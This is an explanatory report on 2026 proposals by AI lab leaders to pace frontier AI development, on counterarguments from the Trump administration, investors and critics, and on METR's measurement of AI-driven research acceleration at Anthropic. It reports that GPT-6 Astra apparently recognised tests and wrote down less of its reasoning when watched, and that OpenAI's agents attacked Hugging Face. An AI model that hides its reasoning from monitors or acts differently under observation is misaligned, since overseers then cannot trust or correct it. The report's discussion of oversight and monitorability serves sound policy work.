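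Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the day's replies. Musk, who had not joined the recent industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators.

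Altman accepted part of that challenge within days. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him saying that the companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they start giving the public some assurance. He also said that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and that progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could have been.

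### Amodei's plan and the law he wants

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors. The second is that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

He also thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

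The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
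3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and do more to stop others from stealing American models or using their outputs to train imitations.

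These measures against China are essential to the plan. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so American companies could use up all of it and still fall short of the year or two he hopes for. They would need China to slow down too, or export controls to lengthen their lead.

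*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for US legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column, sets out its five principles in some detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
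2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who may come from the government or from licensed organisations. The precedent is bank supervision.
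4. Companies observe a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency may lengthen it substantially.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each. It blocks companies from training or deploying models that are too capable for the safeguards they have.

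The thresholds give the government more power than the tests do. An agency could use them to hold back a model that posed no imminent danger, only because its safeguards had not kept up. Amodei suggests giving this role to CAISI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute NIST. But he proposes no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI points out, so Congress or the agency would have to set them, which is the hardest decision in the scheme.

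Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that individual states may exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. They count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a lenient federal law to protect itself, though strict rules can also favour a large company that can afford to comply.

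### How a waiting period works

The waiting period would begin when a developer finishes training a significantly more capable model, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. Capability research would continue in the meantime with older models. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The waiting period limits how often one AI model can help build the next. Each generation takes at least as long as the wait, plus the time for research and training, so a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. The rule doesn't limit how much better each model is than the one before. Progress could still speed up if the improvements grew larger, and the agency would then have to lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*,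 expect a modest effect because the older models are only slightly less capable than the newest ones.

A law would have to specify which models it covers. Otherwise, a developer might train a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and never trigger the rule. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

Defining the exempt work would be harder. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day version covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between that research and safety work. Compute caps have the same problem, and the AI Futures Project's solution for them might also work here. A company that claimed the exemption would have to publish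 what it learned.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment increased, and as people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, a requirement close to Amodei's fifth principle.

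Altman had been moving in this direction for some time. In September he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In early November he wrote that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress. When he announced the new limits, he admitted that it was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

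The limits address a danger that better safeguards might not remove. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei's thresholds let development continue whenever safety measures catch up, but a limit on a model's capabilities relative to people's could hold it back even after its developers had solved alignment.

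To set the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually occur in a text of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* equal to *N*. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and one that gives every correct word a one-in-five chance scores 5, so a lower score is better. (In practice models predict fragments of words, so laboratories would have to agree on the units as well as the text.)

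Perplexity can rank models, but it is less suited to measuring how far a model exceeds people, because models have predicted text better than people for years and nobody called the early ones superintelligent. It is also a poor guide to how a model behaves after its developers train it to act as an agent. OpenAI would need its other evaluations for both, and it has not said how it would combine them or where it would set the first limit.

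It is more definite about what a developer must show to pass the first threshold. The test should focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. A strict test might have stopped OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The company now says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and this is its main argument for shared standards.

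### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis would give the job to a new standards body, overseen by the US government and funded mostly by the industry. Laboratories would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that most of the board would be independent and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026.

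The body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. Experts would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that companies could not train models to pass them. The rules could apply to any frontier model, open or closed, from any country, so they could keep a Chinese model out of the American market, though they would not affect what its developer trained or sold at home.

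Hassabis's proposal does not fully cover recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for research long before releasing it, and a test before release comes too late to prevent that. Amodei's first two principles cover training and internal use for this reason. Altman has similarly criticized the industry's older safety frameworks, which he says concentrated on finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

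Hassabis writes that the body's powers could grow if the situation demanded, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He does not say what would trigger this or whether a company could refuse.

### Which proposals contain a stopping point

Most of these measures would make progress slower or safer without fixing any level at which it would stop.

| Proposal | What a developer could not do | When the restriction would end | Would it create a stopping point? |
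|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's joint pause (June) | Continue frontier development, if all the leading developers had agreed to halt | When society and alignment research had caught up | Yes, a temporary one |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Release a model that failed its tests | When the model passed | No, unless the body coordinated a halt |
| Amodei's waiting period (November) | Use its newest model to improve later ones | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided | No, only a slower approach |
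| Amodei's capability thresholds (November) | Train or deploy a model above a threshold | When its safeguards met the requirement | Yes, a conditional one |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November) | Build AI too far beyond people | When confidence in safety or human capabilities had grown | Yes, but one that could keep rising |

Embedded evaluators would not hold anything back themselves, though any of the joint measures would be much easier to trust with them in place.

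Amodei's thresholds come closest to a safe stopping point in the near term. They would bind all American frontier companies at once, so none would lose its place to another by waiting. A laboratory that could not show that its next model was safe enough would have to wait until it could. But the thresholds would not bind Chinese developers, and nobody has yet said where they should be set.

OpenAI's limits could last longer, but they would take effect late because they apply to AI that already exceeds people. By then, models might be doing most of the research on their successors. Companies would also have a strong incentive to declare that confidence had increased. Altman says society should decide how far AI may go, but he and Brockman have not said who would make that decision or enforce it.

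Amodei of Anthropic asks the most of government, and Altman of OpenAI asks the least. Amodei wants a federal agency that has the power, from the start, to block models. Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later. Altman welcomes federal rules but thinks the laboratories can do much of the work themselves, and that government help is most clearly needed for international coordination. Hassabis's plan is the oldest of the three, and by September he had become the company's chairman, so it may not reflect what its current managers would accept.

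None of the three supports a permanent stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders do support one, and have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Under their bill, a developer could not avoid the ban by showing that its safeguards had improved. The laboratories' proposals would all let development continue if safeguards were good enough, so how much they would restrain anyone depends on who makes that judgment.

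## The case against slowing down

The laboratories' proposals all assume that slower progress would be desirable if it were possible. President Trump, several well-known investors and some fierce critics of the industry reject that assumption, for very different reasons. Trump fears that China would win. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue that delay would postpone cures and growth, and suspect that new rules would protect large companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is the kind of technology that needs a stopping point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues among other things that customers and courts already give companies enough reason to be careful.

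### The race with China

Trump answered Amodei's September call the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said "won't happen", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none. According to RTTNews' *Trump Says AI Going To Be More Good Than Bad* (2026), he expected the good to outweigh the bad "by a lot". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more willing to discuss safety measures, but he told reporters that losing the lead would threaten national security (Republic World, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*).

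Trump did not explain why first place would be so decisive, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had done so in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. In his view, the country that owned the resulting technology would outclass its rivals as thoroughly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's technology was decades ahead. He also thought an authoritarian government that got there first might never lose power.

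*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes a commercial version of the argument, which is that whoever supplies the models other people build on can shape the norms built into them. By the firm's count, 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source AI tools already use Chinese ones. That argument is a reason to release good American open models, whose weights anyone can download. It has less bearing on whether the three laboratories, which mostly keep their best models closed, should train the next generation more slowly.

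The national argument holds only if a slowdown of the length under discussion would end the United States' lead, the lead would bring a lasting advantage, and the winner could control what it had built. Trump himself casts doubt on the first condition. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, he says the country leads by "a lot", in which case it could use some of that lead to work on safety and still finish first. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead this way, arguing that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

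The best reply is that a country gains nothing from building superintelligence first if it cannot control it, however far behind the other side is. Fear of China is also a reason only against slowing down unilaterally, not against an agreement that China joins. The AI Futures Project wants to try such an agreement first.

Trump has used the same reasoning against state laws. In December 2025 he wrote that the American lead "won't last long" if 50 states each had their own rules and approval process, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. This argument supports a single national rulebook, which could be strict.

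### What delay would cost

Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". He also blames regulation for slow growth. In The a16z Show's *Who Runs the World's AI?* (2026), he says that productivity grew three times as fast between 1880 and 1930 as it has since 1971, and twice as fast between 1930 and 1971. AI could bring the old rates back if governments let it. Economists have other explanations for the slowdown, including that electricity and the combustion engine were unusually productive inventions, but the potential gain is large whichever explanation is right.

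For a rough estimate of the deaths that delay would cause, suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would mean some 6 million more deaths. That is about 0.08 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so a year's delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Somebody who puts that chance at 10 per cent, as Hubinger roughly does, should accept the delay even if it removed only a hundredth of the danger.

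So the argument succeeds if the danger is tiny or if delay would barely reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Growth can bring protective inventions sooner, and it makes people rich enough to spend more on safety, so a faster-growing world may face less danger in total. This reasoning works well for hazards that persist while capability stays fixed, such as criminals misusing today's models, but less well when the danger comes from the next model.

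The economist Tyler Cowen is sceptical of anyone who claims to know the odds. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 blog post, he argued that nobody could have foreseen what the printing press would do, and that confident predictions of doom from AI deserve the same suspicion. He thought people should go ahead with AI. But if its effects are so hard to foresee, confident predictions of cures are suspect too, and someone who has no idea what a step will do may prefer to take it slowly.

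*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Cowen, Andreessen and Aschenbrenner among those who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. Yet Cowen's forecast of the economic gains suggests that a delay would cost fairly little. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, because people and institutions would hold it back. Over forty years that would make the economy more than a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been. If the boost started a year late, output in each later year would be only about half a per cent lower than without the delay, or roughly $150 billion a year in an economy the size of America's. That is a large sum, but many people would accept the loss to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe.

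Most proposals for a slowdown, including the AI Futures Project's caps, would leave existing models in use, so doctors and drug researchers could keep learning to use them. Society would lose only the discoveries that require a stronger model.

### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep competitors out. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen accused the AI companies of seeking this, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's account of laws against selling alcohol. Baptists campaigned for such laws out of conviction, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they profited when legal sellers closed. Andreessen thinks AI safety has sincere campaigners too, but he compares the chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers.

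Sacks has made this charge most forcefully. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In August 2026 he criticised the proposals for a standards body, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China won. He pointed out that aircraft and drug regulators can take years to approve a product.

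David Sacks's economic argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $40 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. On 30 November Sacks applied this argument to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing that goes into a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, though developers seldom publish such figures. A threshold that low could cover many companies far from the frontier.

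*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. In PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Andreessen says, from his recollection of private meetings, that Biden officials told him AI would be a game for "two or three big companies" and that investors should not fund start-ups. Horowitz worries most about open models, which he argues are critical for security and competition in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). That discussion also covers what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate the field.

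Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the historical example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in forty years. The column adds that Anthropic's early investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. It objects that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for audits, whose cost a big company can absorb, and ignored liability, whose cost grows with the harm a product does. Amodei has since answered this objection with a November outline that would leave companies open to lawsuits.

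Critics also doubt whether the evaluators would be independent. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to embarrass its client. Amodei's proposal to let government or licensed organisations do the evaluations would help, provided the laboratory could not choose or dismiss them.

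The writer Cory Doctorow reaches a similar conclusion from the left. His main complaint about AI concerns labour. Willison (2025) quotes his view that AI companies attract investors by promising that employers will sack workers and share the saved wages with the companies. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, explains why he thinks those companies would welcome a halt:

1. Customers can switch from one chatbot to another at almost no cost.
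2. A company therefore can't build a model once and live off it. It has to keep paying for a better one before a rival wins its customers.
3. A pact to stop competing would end this ruinous spending, but it would break antitrust law, and customers could still turn to cheap Chinese open models.
4. If the government accepts that superintelligence threatens everyone, it can permit the pact and ban the open models.

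Doctorow notes that large technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's engineers. Like those who say the laboratories cannot stop by themselves, he sees competition as a trap. But he thinks the companies want to escape it to save money, and he dismisses claims of danger as marketing.

A law can enrich Anthropic and still prevent a disaster, so critics who object that someone profits from a rule must also show that it adds little safety, or that another rule would add as much with less harm to competition. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing need not lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. New airlines, for example, entered the market after Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares in 1978, though aircraft still had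 to pass federal safety tests.

A common limit on speed resembles a cartel more than a safety test does, because a cartel also restricts what its members produce, while a safety test lets in anyone who passes. Amodei says his law would set thresholds high enough to exempt small developers. That would remove most of the burden on start-ups, but a newcomer that wanted to reach the frontier would still have to bear it.

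Opponents of regulation have interests as well. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in the start-ups they want to protect, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a successful lobbying effort that May. Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down without waiting for Washington was a fairer test of motives. Anthropic partly met it in November. According to UA.News, it delayed its next model and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. A company interested only in keeping out competitors would have had little reason to do that, though a six-week delay is a small sacrifice.

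### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole debate rests on a misjudgment of how fast AI can change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between new methods, the products that companies build with them and the spread of those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, firms and public offices take much longer to change how they work, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

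They also expect ordinary methods to keep AI under control. They argue that a clever system has only the power people give it, and that people can monitor it, restrict its permissions and add fail-safes even if nobody has solved alignment. They favour resilience, which means strengthening defences so that society can absorb whatever goes wrong. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because a failure at any one of them would then do more damage. But they do support some regulation, such as measures for transparency and incident reporting.

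In later essays they have stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Late in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. All five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Much of the two groups' disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will appear.

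The argument depends on slow adoption giving people time to notice harm and respond. The best reply is that some of the most worrying uses don't depend on wider adoption. Laboratories can use their own models first, and Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to models without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Whether that work leads to runaway improvement depends on technical limits, but slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Resilience works when the first accidents are small enough to learn from, as that attack was, but it offers much less protection against an accident from which people can't recover.

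### Customers and courts

The remaining argument is that competition rewards safety. David Sacks said in a post that companies already face liability for harm and that customers punish unpredictable models (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He told CBS that safety was up to developers and that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). If he is right, a careless laboratory would lose the race, so the pressure to stay ahead would also push laboratories to be careful.

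This works well for faults that customers can see and that hurt them. A business will drop a coding agent that deletes its files, and as Doctorow describes, it can switch easily. But the customers in his example left ChatGPT because Claude had improved. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model would deceive its developers, and few will give up a better product to protect strangers. If a laboratory uses a model only for its own research, there are no outside customers who could leave.

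Self-driving cars show both the strength and the limits of the mechanism. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the service a little over a year later. Carelessness had ruined a competitor, but a regulator had acted first, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the accident.

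Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a worse precedent. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max before the fatal crash in 2018, even though it had wealthy, expert customers and faced enormous lawsuits if an aircraft crashed.

Liability could deter companies even where customers can't, since courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to lose at most $10 billion, so it has reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger warrants. A disaster that killed everyone would lead to no damages at all, because there would be no courts to award them.

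The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have turned into uninsurable catastrophes, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Companies would then pay for the worst risks before a catastrophe happened. Courts would have to estimate how close an accident had come to catastrophe, and insurers would have to price a risk without any past losses to go on. Such liability could still help companies hold back. Fudenberg and Koh, whose model of the race assumes that firms care only about their own profits, observe that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses.

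### How the arguments conflict

People who oppose a slowdown often combine several of these arguments, some of which conflict. The national argument depends on AI being so powerful that a lead of months could decide which country dominates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. If they are right, being first to train a model matters much less than using it well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. On that view, the United States could accept slower progress at the frontier and focus on training engineers and helping firms adopt AI.

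If a few months could decide the balance of power, AI would also be advancing too fast for courts, customers and ordinary institutions to correct its mistakes. The premise that makes the race worth winning therefore strengthens the case for caution. It also makes a long delay more dangerous, so anyone who accepts it has to weigh two serious risks, uncorrected mistakes and losing the race.

The case for open models conflicts with the case for racing in another way, because anyone, including Chinese developers, can download an open American model. Horowitz answers, in The a16z Show's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, that American laboratories could never have kept their secrets from China. But if secrets leak that easily, the United States cannot hold a long lead by racing, because its rivals will soon have whatever it builds.

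## Does AI-driven AI research speed up without limit or level off?

If AI capability levelled off by itself, the laboratories could stop without trusting one another. Whether it levels off depends on how long AI-driven research keeps producing gains, and whether those gains grow or shrink as models take over more of the work.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

Software efficiency is the amount of capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. When researchers find a better training method, the same chips can train a better model or run more copies of it. If those copies do research, the laboratory finds the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

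Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and the laboratory has twice the research capacity. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if *r* is above one and slow down if it is below one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

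| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | just under 3 years | 5 years | 31 years |

Taken literally, the *r* = 2 column reaches infinite efficiency in the 41st month, which no real process does. At some point good ideas would run low and *r* would fall below one, so the practical question is how far capability would advance before then. In the *r* = 0.5 column, progress never stops, but after a few doublings it would be so slow that hardly anyone would notice it.

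Nobody knows the value of *r* for frontier AI. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The futurist Ramez Naam concludes the opposite in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop works like a chain reaction, then at a fifth of the required strength each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, and all the later improvements together add up to only a quarter of the first. Naam wrote in September 2026, before the most detailed measurements came out, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

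### Chips, experiments and people

The table assumes that research needs only researchers and that all of them are AI models. In practice, AI speeds up only some of the work. If it makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if a laboratory's researchers spend half their time coding, even instant coding would only double its pace.

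In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If AI sped up 55 per cent of their work that much and did nothing for the other 45 per cent, research would go only about twice as fast. METR, the independent evaluator, considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

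Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that a laboratory can write far more code without a comparable rise in research progress. When code becomes easier to write, people also write it for ideas they would once have thought not worth testing. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

Experiments also need chips. If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers but not its computing power, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more as other limits ease. At the time, its agents were already putting in 3.1 working days for each day a person worked.

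People are another limit, because they still choose OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. But a laboratory could remove that limit at any time by letting models make more of these decisions. A plateau that depends on human judgement is therefore partly the laboratory's choice, and pressure from rivals may lead it to hand more decisions to models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

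The most thorough attempt to measure this feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

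The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

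The result depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. The result also depends on unreleased models, since Anthropic's own earlier figure, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the chart as a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A bigger model could produce such a jump without any feedback, but the steeper slope is harder to explain that way.

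METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and people at Anthropic told it that models mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make major contributions alone. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not trying to confirm its own forecast.

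Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but feared "handing out a roadmap". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether progress will level off. METR says it saw no sign that algorithms, chips, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

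A doubling of speed could be the early part of a loop that keeps accelerating. It could also mean that Anthropic has handed about half of its work to models, in which case the pace would stay near double until they learned to do the other half.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models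 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in its amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for acceleration. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, though it comes from the people with the best access to the evidence.

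Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Algorithmic progress can continue without ever larger training runs, which supports the case for continued acceleration. But laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments that use computing power, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

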